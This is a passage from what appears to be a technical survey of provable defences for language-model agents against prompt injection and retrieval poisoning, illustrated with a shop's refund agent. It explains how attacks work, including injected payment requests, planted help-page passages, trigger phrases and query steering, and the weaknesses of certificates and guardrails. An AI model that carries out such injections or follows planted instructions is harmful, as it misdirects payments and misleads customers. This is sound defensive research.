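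For programs that use endorsement, LLMbda's theorem guarantees only that changing integrity labels can't leak secrets. It doesn't limit the influence of endorsed text, because the purpose of endorsement is to allow that influence. A program can therefore endorse every passage and still satisfy the theorem.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda. Randori practises on artificial data and fixes its program and any endorsements before it reads real files. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with checks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the task was to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent paid because its program had endorsed the file.

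When the researchers removed endorsement, that attack failed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With only 16 different tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, three of the tasks cannot be completed without endorsement, because they require the agent to act on an untrusted file.

To judge a claim of noninterference, a reader therefore needs a list of the endorsements and the worst value an attacker could supply for each. In the refund agent, a wrong "yes" costs at most 200 euros per order because the limit on actions still applies.

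Protecting secrets poses the same problem in reverse, since useful software must sometimes release them. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) prove that protected records in their system, FlowSeal, reach less protected places only through a controlled release. But a language model decides whether a proposed output reveals a record, and the proof doesn't cover that judgement.

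### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also considers noninterference too strict. An assistant whose job is to answer every meeting request with its user's free times violates it, because what a stranger receives depends on the user's calendar. Dongol instead compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when the reference agent would also reveal the difference. The calendar replies pass this test, but an assistant that follows an injected instruction to send a password reset code fails it, because the reference agent never sends one.

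Dongol uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute this property for 25 small example agents. The main general result is that if an agent permanently loses every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as it first reads untrusted text, every plan is relatively secure, whatever instructions the model obeys. Withdrawing the tools any later leaves time for an injected instruction to call them. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages.

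A person's approval also has to be specific. If Anna approves the use of email in general, an injected call can use up that approval by sending something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, but the timing of the reply can still reveal whether a secret matches that message.

An agent can pass the test without being useful. If the refund agent lost its email tool after the first search, it would be relatively secure but could never answer anyone by email. The definition also accepts some serious leaks. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guessed discount code is correct. For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them, so an agent counts as relatively secure even if an injection can make it reveal the whole code. Dongol's stricter version rejects this case by requiring that the attacker's input to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

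The results don't apply to the refund agent's loop. They cover leaks but not wrongful actions such as a refund to Boris. They exclude agents whose language model chooses every call, because such agents have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. They also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, which includes every search tool.

### Attackers who know the defence

A noninterference theorem covers every possible text, including text written by an attacker who has studied the defence, while a benchmark covers only a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the headline results for FIDES, CaMeL and similar systems come from such benchmarks. Twelve earlier defences, which relied on methods such as filters and special training, also did well on fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers later broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

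Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks tool calls against permission rules, using both ordinary attacks and an attack adapted to it. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers used a weak model and only one kind of adaptive attack, and they describe the result only as consistent with the hypothesis that such defences are harder to beat. They did not test FIDES or CaMeL.

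An attacker targeting a verified system would do better to look for a mistake in the proof's assumptions, and the labels are an obvious place to start. Narisetty and colleagues note that a user can be tricked into pasting hostile text into a trusted message, and that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. If someone at the shop imported customer reviews into the staff index, the reviews could influence who gets a refund, even though every theorem about the agent would still be true.

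## What can be proved about the language model and the retriever themselves

An endorsed answer can decide whether Anna gets her refund. A language model reads the policy passages and reports whether they cover her damage, and the proofs so far hold whichever answer it gives. The shop would also like to prove that the answer is right, or at least rarely wrong, and that the retriever found the right policy. These claims are about the learned parts, so the havoc assumption can't support them.

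### The cost of an exact answer

A neural network is a fixed calculation, so in principle a program can prove things about it, as it can about other code. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Once we know which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The paper also shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

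Verifying a neural network doesn't always require checking both cases, active and inactive, for every ReLU. The program Reluplex splits a ReLU into these cases only when it has to. It proved several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

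Language models have billions of weights and a complicated structure, and exact solvers do not scale to them, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026). Faster methods replace each layer with a rough approximation, and the errors build up until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

A verifier could instead ignore the weights and only submit inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such a verifier, to be sound, must in the worst case try every input, since the model might fail only on the one left out. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000¹⁰ inputs of 10 tokens, or about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and the refund agent's inputs can be thousands of tokens long.

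Agarwal and colleagues hope to avoid this by translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing algorithms can analyse. So far their translation is approximate and covers a model with one attention layer. It also starts by evaluating the network on all strings up to a chosen length, so it faces the same exponential growth in the number of strings.

### No formula for "harmful" or "true"

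Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would have no property to check. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that whether code is secure is undecidable in general. Researchers therefore use a checker, such as a list of forbidden strings or a trained classifier, and prove results about what it accepts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) proves that for any list of language models that a program could generate, there is a computable "ground truth" that every model on the list gets wrong at least once. The proof defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

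Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a model free of hallucinations is impossible, but they choose the ground truth in their proof to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the shop's refund policy. A lookup table could answer any finite list of questions correctly. The shop still has the earlier problem that a verifier has nothing to compare the answers with.

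### No natural limit on the input

Verifiers for image classifiers often prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Kezins and colleagues note that text has no good equivalent of a small pixel change. Adding "not" to a refund policy is a tiny edit that should reverse the answer, while rewording the whole policy might not change the answer at all.

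The shop can't require a correct answer on every possible passage either. If a planted page says that the shop covers damage for ten years, a model that reads it perfectly will give the wrong answer. A provable claim has to restrict the passages by fixing them exactly, assuming they come from a probability distribution, or limiting how many an attacker controls, as certificates based on voting over passages do.

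### Bounds for one exact prompt

BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, takes a complete, fixed prompt and a rule that a program can check on the response. It computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response obeys the rule, so the true probability is certain to lie between them.

A language model generates a reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible replies form a tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that reply. Suppose the shop's rule is that a reply to Anna must not contain another customer's email address. After BEAVER has explored part of the tree, the complete replies that obey the rule might have a total probability of 0.80, those that break it 0.03, and the unfinished branches 0.17. The probability of a reply that obeys the rule is then between 0.80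 and 0.97.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished branch. It can stop at any time with valid bounds, or continue until no unfinished branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind reaches the tolerance with fewer runs of the model. However, the tolerance applies to each branch separately. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER could leave 400 branches unfinished, each with a probability of 0.0005, and the bounds would be 0.2 apart.

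The researchers tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each task, with adversarial instructions added, and limited responses on the two tasks below to 32 tokens. They call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that the response obeys the rule less than 90% of the time, and safe if it proves at least 90%:

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
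|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that samples whole responses and adds up their probabilities, but only 1.2 times as many on insecure code. Verifying each prompt took about two minutes.

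"Safe" is a weak standard here, because responses to a safe prompt may still break the rule one time in ten. At 10,000 requests a day, that would allow 1,000 violations. The toxicity results also depend on a learned classifier called Detoxify, so they are proofs about how Detoxify would score the responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues also treated their prompts as a random sample from a larger set of adversarial prompts. On a third task, about leaking email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the larger set was risky for every model. Their introduction gives this figure for all tasks, but their detailed results include lower bounds of 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

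Because a typed action is short, the shop could use BEAVER to bound the probability that the refund agent's model requests a refund in response to one exact prompt, provided that the model makes the request immediately. The prompt includes the customer's message and the retrieved passages, so the shop would have to repeat the calculation if even one word changed.

If the model reasons at length before answering, BEAVER can bound only what follows a particular piece of reasoning. The reasoning is not a reliable guide to the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models on code. When the draft code in the reasoning passed the checker, BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

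BEAVER also needs the probability of every possible next token, which the shop can't get through a typical commercial language model interface. The bounds hold only at temperature 1, the setting that samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

### Cutting generation down to likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies model checking to the same kind of tree. Its program, LLMCHECKER, treats generation as a Markov chain whose states are the texts produced so far. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.8, or it reaches a maximum number of tokens, such as 15. All other tokens lead to a dead end. A model checker then computes the probability of a property, for example that the text leans towards male terms at some point.

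The experiments used six models with up to 7 billion parameters and generated between 2 and 10 tokens. For Mistral 7B, generating five tokens after "The player won because" produced a chain with about 255,000 states. Building and checking the chain took about 13 hours and gave a 3.65% probability of male-leaning text.

The figure of 3.65% is exact for the shortened chain, but it is only a lower bound for Mistral itself, because some of the text in the dead ends might also lean towards male terms. With a threshold of 0.8, the chain may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original probability after five steps, and even less when the limit of 15 tokens applies.

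For the same reason, a result of 0 does not prove that a model never does something. Gross and colleagues' result of 0 for BERT and Gemma 7B on this prompt is vacuous, because neither model produced useful text. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens to save time, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its bounds apply to the full model.

### Proving that a rare failure exists

Some failures are so unlikely that sampling would almost never find one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for them directly in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* and compute a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one prompt. They treat the absence of harm as a safety property, so the search can stop extending a response as soon as it becomes harmful and add the probability of that partial response to the bound.

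A comparison of the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses guides the search, which favours branches whose activations resemble those of the harmful responses. The proof holds even if this guide is wrong, because every harmful response the search finds is counted at its true probability.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the method proved that Llama 3.2 3B, sampled at temperature 1, has at least a 4 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful response to one test prompt. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 5%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound on another prompt was about 2 in 100 trillion. In both cases, the checker only looked for a few listed terms.

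If customers sent the Llama prompt 10,000 times a day, the shop should expect a harmful response at least once every eight months on average. The sampling result allows a rate of up to 5%, so it could also happen hundreds of times a day. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and found that it also proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did.

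### Proofs about guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier gives a text a score for how harmful it is, and the surrounding software blocks texts that score above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step of each. By then the classifier has turned the text into a vector x. The last step computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

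where w and b are learned and σ is an increasing function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The researchers drew a box around the vectors of 10,000 known toxic texts. Since σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is at the corner that has the lower end of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper end of each coordinate with a negative one. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

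All three classifiers failed, both with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of texts. The single-box result adds little to ordinary testing, because some of the 10,000 texts had already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold, and a box containing all of them was bound to fail.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the vectors and computed the probability that the classifier flags a point drawn from them. The probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In a test on 200 texts, however, GPT-2 had the lowest accuracy, at 80%, while BERT had 90% and Llama 98.5%. Lowering the threshold raised the probability for BERT to 100%, but at that threshold the classifier flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

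These proofs concern regions of the classifier's internal space, and nobody knows exactly which texts fall in them. Some points in a box may not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a counterexample back into words. New harmful texts may also fall outside the box. When the researchers held back some toxic texts, the single box for Llama contained only 23% of them. Even if a box had passed verification, an attacker could write a hostile passage outside it.

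### What 3,000 clean tests show

The methods above bound single responses or single steps. To estimate how often the whole agent gets a refund wrong, the shop can test it, as in the earlier example where 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below 0.1%. Let p be the highest failure rate that n independent clean tests leave plausible at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

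Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper bound of 0.12% for 3,000 tests without a failure. The one-sided bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the one-sided bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The bound holds only if the shop draws each test independently of the others from the kind of requests it cares about, sets the number of tests in advance, and judges each result correctly. If developers fix the agent after a failure and rerun the same tests, a run without failures no longer supports the bound.

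An attacker can make the bound irrelevant by changing the distribution of requests. Suppose the agent wrongly pays whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one ordinary request in 100,000. There is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 tests contains it. The agent then passes, and the bound is correct, because the agent fails on only 0.001% of ordinary requests. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message and make the agent fail every time. Planting the phrase in a help page that the retriever returns for every kettle would have the same effect on honest customers' requests.

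If the shop tests the agent on attacks instead, the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection, so it doesn't cover the adaptive attackers described earlier.

### What the retriever can return

The retriever's embedding model is learned, but the code that searches the vectors it produces is ordinary software. If this code compares the query's vector with every passage's vector, an engineer can prove that the five passages it returns are the closest. With 10,000 passages and vectors of 1,000 numbers, each search needs about ten million multiplications, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second.

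Much larger corpora usually need approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only some of the passages. For any given query, one family of methods, locality-sensitive hashing, provably returns a passage at most c times as far away as the closest one, with a probability that the designer can choose. If c is 1.1 and the closest passage is the right policy, at a distance of 0.80, returning a hostile comment at 0.88 still satisfies the guarantee. The probability comes from random choices made while building the index, so the guarantee doesn't protect against someone who probes the finished index for queries that fail. The popular graph-based indexes, as used in practice, generally have no such guarantee, and developers instead measure how many of the closest passages these indexes find.

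Even exact search can only return sets of passages that some query vector selects. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on how many such sets there can be. Let the corpus have n documents, and let every document and query be a vector of length 1 with d coordinates. Suppose that for every set of k documents, some query scores all of them at least 2γ higher than every other document. Then

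d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof first shows that queries selecting different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of these balls.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical in practice, the refund agent needs embeddings with at least 18 dimensions to retrieve five results from 10,000 passages. Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out for the shop. A system that returns 1,000 documents from ten million would need at least 4,257 dimensions, slightly more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings used in research.

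The theorem depends on the margin. Without a margin, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, because one can place the documents on a curve where every set of k documents has a query that selects it. The score differences then become tiny as the corpus grows, so rounding or noise would change the results.

Real embeddings need many more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. This took more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, although the theorem requires only 4. They extended a curve fitted to small cases and estimate that 512 dimensions can handle about 500,000 documents and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million. These estimates show where their training method would stop working, but a solution may still exist beyond that point. Leading embedding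 models also failed a simple test they wrote, with questions such as "who likes apples?"

An agent can partly avoid this limit by searching more than once, since two queries together may return both the damage policy and the importer's terms when no single query does. But the shop still has no proof that the agent will choose the right queries or that the passages it finds are genuine, because even a retriever that works correctly can return a poisoned passage.

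## Certifying an answer when some passages are corrupted

If an attacker wrote only one of the five passages that the refund agent retrieves, the other four may outweigh it, but if the attacker wrote all five, the agent has little chance of finding the right policy. Several methods use this idea to produce a certificate, a proof that a limited number of corrupted passages could not have changed the answer, whatever they contained.

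### Voting on separate answers

Suppose Anna asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the system retrieves five passages. Normally the language model reads them all together, so one hostile passage can affect everything it writes. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The orchestration code gives the model one passage at a time, collects five answers and takes a vote, so a corrupted passage controls at most one answer.

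Suppose four passages lead to "30 days" and one to "14 days". An attacker who rewrites one of the four can make the vote 3 to 2, and "30 days" still wins. Rewriting two can make it 2 to 3, so the certificate covers one corrupted passage. Rewriting a passage can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must be more than twice the number of corrupted passages.

Attackers more often add passages than rewrite them, and each added passage pushes the lowest-ranked one off the list. For this case, Xiang and colleagues count only the votes from passages certain to remain, and they require the winning answer's lead among those votes to exceed the number of passages added. If "14 days" came from the fourth or fifth passage, two added passages leave three votes for "30 days" and can add only two against it, so the certificate covers two added passages. If "14 days" came from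 a higher-ranked passage, the remaining votes favor "30 days" by only 2 to 1, and two added passages can reverse the result.

The proof holds whatever the language model does with a corrupted passage, but it requires the model to always give the same answer from the same clean passage. The researchers therefore have the model choose the most probable token at every step.

The limit on corrupted passages is also an assumption, and the shop would have to justify it separately. Xiang and colleagues consider web search, where pushing many hostile pages to the top of the results is difficult. A help page that anyone can comment on has no such protection. The PoisonedRAG attack described earlier used as few as five planted documents, enough to fill the agent's results. Some defences, such as those in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), therefore work at the retrieval stage.

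### Free text and the certified results

A simple vote requires a fixed list of answers. For free text, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the frequent ones. The language model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages.

Suppose the code keeps words that appear in at least two answers. After the attacker adds one passage, four clean answers remain, of which three contain "30 days" and one contains "receipt". The attacker can't remove "30 days". A corrupted answer can raise the count for "receipt" to two, but the count for "10 years" only to one. The keywords are therefore either "30 days" alone or "30 days" and "receipt", and the certifier runs the model on both sets and takes the worse result. A variant for longer texts adds up the probabilities of each next token across passages,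 and one corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

The table shows RobustRAG's results with ten passages on 100 questions per task. The first number is the percentage of answers that are correct without an attack, and the second is the percentage certified correct under any attack that corrupts one passage. The short-answer results use keyword counts.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
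|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 81 / 71 | 78 / 69 |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 71 / 38 | 64 / 34 |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 61 / 26 | 56 / 31 |

With five corrupted passages out of ten, the certified share is zero. The certified share can also be well below the accuracy measured under attack. When attacked with planted instructions, the Mistral system still got 72% of the RealtimeQA short answers right, compared with a certified 38%. The gap could mean that the attacks were weak or that the proof is too cautious.

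A response counts as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it, so "30 days, or ten years under the new policy" would pass. For some of the biographies that RobustRAG wrote, the researchers estimated the worst case from 100 sampled responses. Those scores aren't proofs, because the sample may not include the worst response.

Computing these certificates requires the clean passages and the right answer, which the shop has only in tests. In operation, it can still take a plain vote. If the vote is 4 to 1 and at most one passage is corrupted, the vote without the attack would have been at least 3 to 2 for the same answer. The attack therefore didn't change the answer, though the answer may still be false.

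### When the clean passages are not enough

Voting needs several passages that each contain the whole answer. Suppose one passage refers Anna to the importer's terms, as in the earlier example, and another gives those terms as 14 days. Neither answers Anna's question alone. RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages and take one answer from each group. For Mistral, groups of three removed a 7-point loss of accuracy on the RealtimeQA short answers. The certified share fell because grouping leaves fewer votes and one corrupted passage can change its whole group's answer.

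Grouping may not help Anna either. If only one group contains both passages, the right answer gets one vote, and a single corrupted passage can erase a one-vote lead. A certificate requires at least two groups that each contain the complete evidence and that the attacker can't corrupt.

Uncorrupted passages can also agree on a false answer. Suppose the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 but left five old help pages in the corpus. The vote is 5 to 0 for "30 days", and the certificate covers two rewritten passages, one more than for the 4 to 1 vote. The certificate for the false answer gets stronger as more of the passages repeat the same outdated information.

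*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured how much errors of this kind harm ordinary retrieval, using exam questions and documents rewritten to contain mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.6% of questions correctly with clean documents, 42.3% with no documents, and 27% with documents that gave a plausible wrong answer. The clean documents were written from the exam questions and stated the answers outright, so 98.6% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary retrieval. The experiment didn't test voting. But a vote can't correct an error that every passage shares, so the shop has to remove old pages or have its code check their dates.

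### Certifying the passages instead of the answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages as vectors to avoid the separate model calls that slow RobustRAG. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and joins the three passage vectors in each group into one long vector. For each group, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all groups lie, then picks the group with the smallest such angle. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's passage vectors. For commercial models, the system first turns this average back into text.

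The method works only if most groups contain no corrupted passages. One corrupted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. The method can therefore handle only one corrupted passage. The paper's "20%" poisoning rate also amounts to one passage, since 20% of eight is 1.6, rounded down.

The certificate bounds the angle by which corrupted passages can turn the chosen group's vector. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average bound was between 0.93 and 1.91 radians (53 to 109 degrees), depending on the model and dataset. These bounds are loose, since vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero. Even a tight bound wouldn't certify an answer, because no theorem establishes how far a vector must turn before the answer changes, for example from "30 days" to "10 years".

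Tan and colleagues say that their method doesn't assume strict separation between clean and poisoned passages. But in their appendix, they need a similar assumption about groups of passages to show that the chosen group is clean. With more passages, the system examines only 200 randomly chosen groups. They prove that this sampling tends to make the radius too small, so it may not be a valid upper bound.

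The measured results are better than the certificate. Here is the percentage of correct answers under attack, followed by the percentage of successful attacks:

| Dataset | RobustRAG, Mistral | PRA-RAG, Mistral | RobustRAG, Vicuna | PRA-RAG, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| MS MARCO | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| HotpotQA | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

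PRA-RAG stopped more attacks throughout and took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG. With Mistral, PRA-RAG was less accurate than RobustRAG on all three datasets, although the paper claims higher accuracy. The gap was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

Another approach removes suspicious passages and lets the model read the rest together, so it can still combine information from them. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gets a separate answer from each passage, uses a learned detector to find contradictions between answers, and keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If the detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half the passages are corrupted, exactly the clean passages remain.

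For a detector that makes mistakes, their theorem allows at most a fifth of the passages to be corrupted and guarantees a high probability of success once there are enough passages, without specifying how many are enough. It also requires the detector's rate of false alarms between clean answers to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of clean passages. That is 12.5% for four clean passages but 3.1% for sixteen, so adding clean passages requires a detector with a lower false-alarm rate. Some attacks would also cause no contradiction, such as a planted passage that agrees Anna has 30 days but adds a link to a fake returns page.

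In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model and remove the outliers. They prove that only clean passages remain if most passages are clean and the corrupted ones differ enough from them in their effect on that model. They don't claim that every false passage differs this much. They assume an attacker who may know the method but has no access to the separate model, whereas RobustRAG's certificates hold against an attacker who knows everything.

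### Bounding how often the right answer is missing

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and bounds how often the right one is missing. It sets no limit on the number of corrupted passages. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to the retriever and then to the language model.

Suppose the shop has 300 past questions for which staff have marked the right passage. The code records the distance between each question and its right passage. For a new question, it keeps every passage within the 286th smallest of these distances. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. The distance between the new question and its right passage is then equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks, so the code keeps that passage with probability at least 286/301, just over 95%.

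The language model then generates 30 answers from each passage kept. The code groups answers with the same meaning and keeps the frequent ones, using a threshold that it sets in the same way. If each stage misses at most 5% of the time, the final set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

This assumes that the retriever can place the right passage in its top 20 and that one of the 30 answers is right. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met these conditions, so the 90% doesn't cover a question whose policy is missing from the corpus. They also used a lenient test, counting an answer as right if its word-overlap score was above 0.3. That test would accept "within 10 years of purchase" when the right answer is "within 30 days of purchase", because the two have a score of 0.6.

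A set of answers is awkward for an agent that has to act. If the set contains both "refund" and "don't refund", the code can pass the case to a staff member. If it contains one answer, the agent can act on it, but the 90% is an average over all questions. If half the questions produce a single answer and all the misses are among them, 20% of those answers are wrong.

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) computes an upper bound on a system's average error from a calibration set. If none of the calibration answers has any error, the bound is the same as for that number of clean test runs. As with test runs, the guarantee can fail when the data change after calibration, as Kang and colleagues note. They offer an extension for changes of limited size, but using it requires knowing the limit.

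A legitimate change of policy can suddenly break exchangeability, and the shop then needs new calibration data. An attacker can do more damage while barely changing average coverage. If kettle questions make up 1% of requests and the attacker targets only those, coverage falls by at most one point, from 90% to 89%, even if every kettle answer is wrong.

### From one answer to a loop

All these methods treat the question as fixed. But the refund agent writes its next query after reading earlier results, so a corrupted passage can affect the next search as well as the current answer. Suppose the first search stays within the limit of one corrupted passage, and that passage says returns depend on "rule K-113", a phrase found only on the attacker's pages. If the agent then searches for that phrase, all five results may be corrupted, which would exceed the limit.

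The attacker may not need to steer the agent. A single planted page about kettles can appear in all 11 searches the agent has time for, so a few planted pages in the corpus can affect many searches.

Voting can prevent steering under strict conditions. Suppose each search answers a question with a fixed list of choices, the certificate holds, and the agent passes on only the winning answer. That answer is then the same with or without the attack. If the language model is deterministic, the next query is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to the next search. However, the agent has to discard the retrieved passages, which an ordinary loop keeps in the model's input.

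With free text, the certificate narrows the output only to a set of possible responses. These may all contain "30 days" and still lead to different queries. If each search allows four responses, a proof has to cover all 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) possible sequences of responses over 11 searches.

Longer chains are also less likely to be fully certified. If 71% of answers have a certificate and the steps are independent, all three answers in a chain have one only 36% of the time. If only 38% of answers have one, this falls to about 5%. Conformal guarantees weaken too, since three sets that each miss 10% of the time could together miss up to 30% of the time. Later queries depend on earlier answers, so they aren't exchangeable with ordinary customer questions. The shop could avoid both problems by calibrating on complete requests and judging only the final answer, but the resulting bound still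 wouldn't cover an attack.

A certificate for the whole loop would need a limit on corrupted passages for every query the agent could reach, including those an attacker steers it towards. It would also need to cover everything the agent carries from one search to the next, including its memory, and combine the steps into a claim about the final answer. Nobody seems to have published such a certificate. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need several passages to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler questions, each with its own certificate. If the agent chooses later questions after reading earlier passages, someone would still have to prove that an attacker can't influence the choice.

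The agent could instead write all its queries before it reads anything, as CaMeL does with its program. Corrupted passages then can't affect the queries, and the shop can certify each search separately, provided the limit on corrupted passages holds for each one. But this again rules out searches that depend on a passage's contents, such as the one for the importer's terms.

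## Proving recovery: undoing actions and cleaning memory

Every certificate and label in the earlier sections depends on assumptions that sometimes fail. For example, suppose someone imports customer reviews into the staff index, the agent pays Boris 180 euros for a kettle that works, and a note about his "standing approval" stays in its memory. The shop then needs the agent to return to a good state and would like a proof that it will.

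### What a recovery guarantee claims

Edsger Dijkstra defined the idea in 1974 for networks of machines that can see only their neighbours. He called a system self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many steps, wherever it starts, and then remains in legitimate states. A recovery guarantee for an agent needs the same two parts. Let D be the damaged states that the proof covers, P the permitted states and k a number of steps:

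- **Convergence.** Every run that starts in D reaches P within k steps.
- **Closure.** No step leads from a state in P to a state outside it.

Dijkstra's D contains every possible state. The shop can't promise recovery from every state, because no software can get back money that Boris has already spent. So a claim that an agent "recovers from attacks" means little unless it specifies D, P and k.

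The proof of convergence needs a quantity that keeps falling, like the counter that bounded the loop. For example, a memory might hold 40 poisoned notes. A clean-up program deletes 10 on each pass, and between passes the agent writes at most 3 new ones by summarising those that remain. In the worst case, the number left falls from 40 to 33, 26, 19, 12, 5 and then 0, so k is six passes. If the agent could write 10 new ones between passes, the number might never fall.

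Closure fails if the hostile comment is still on the help page, because the agent can retrieve it again and write a new note. So the shop has to clean the corpus before it cleans the memory. The calculation also assumes that the program can recognise a poisoned note, which is the hard part.

The choice of P matters as much. If P requires only that the memory contain no hostile text, deleting the whole memory counts as a perfect recovery. But the shop presumably also wants to keep its record of past refunds and its list of customers waiting for a reply.

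### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state to which the orchestration code can return. It restores only what the shop's own software controls, so the agent's effects fall into three groups:

| Effect | Kind | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Note in memory, unsent draft | reversible | restore the earlier version |
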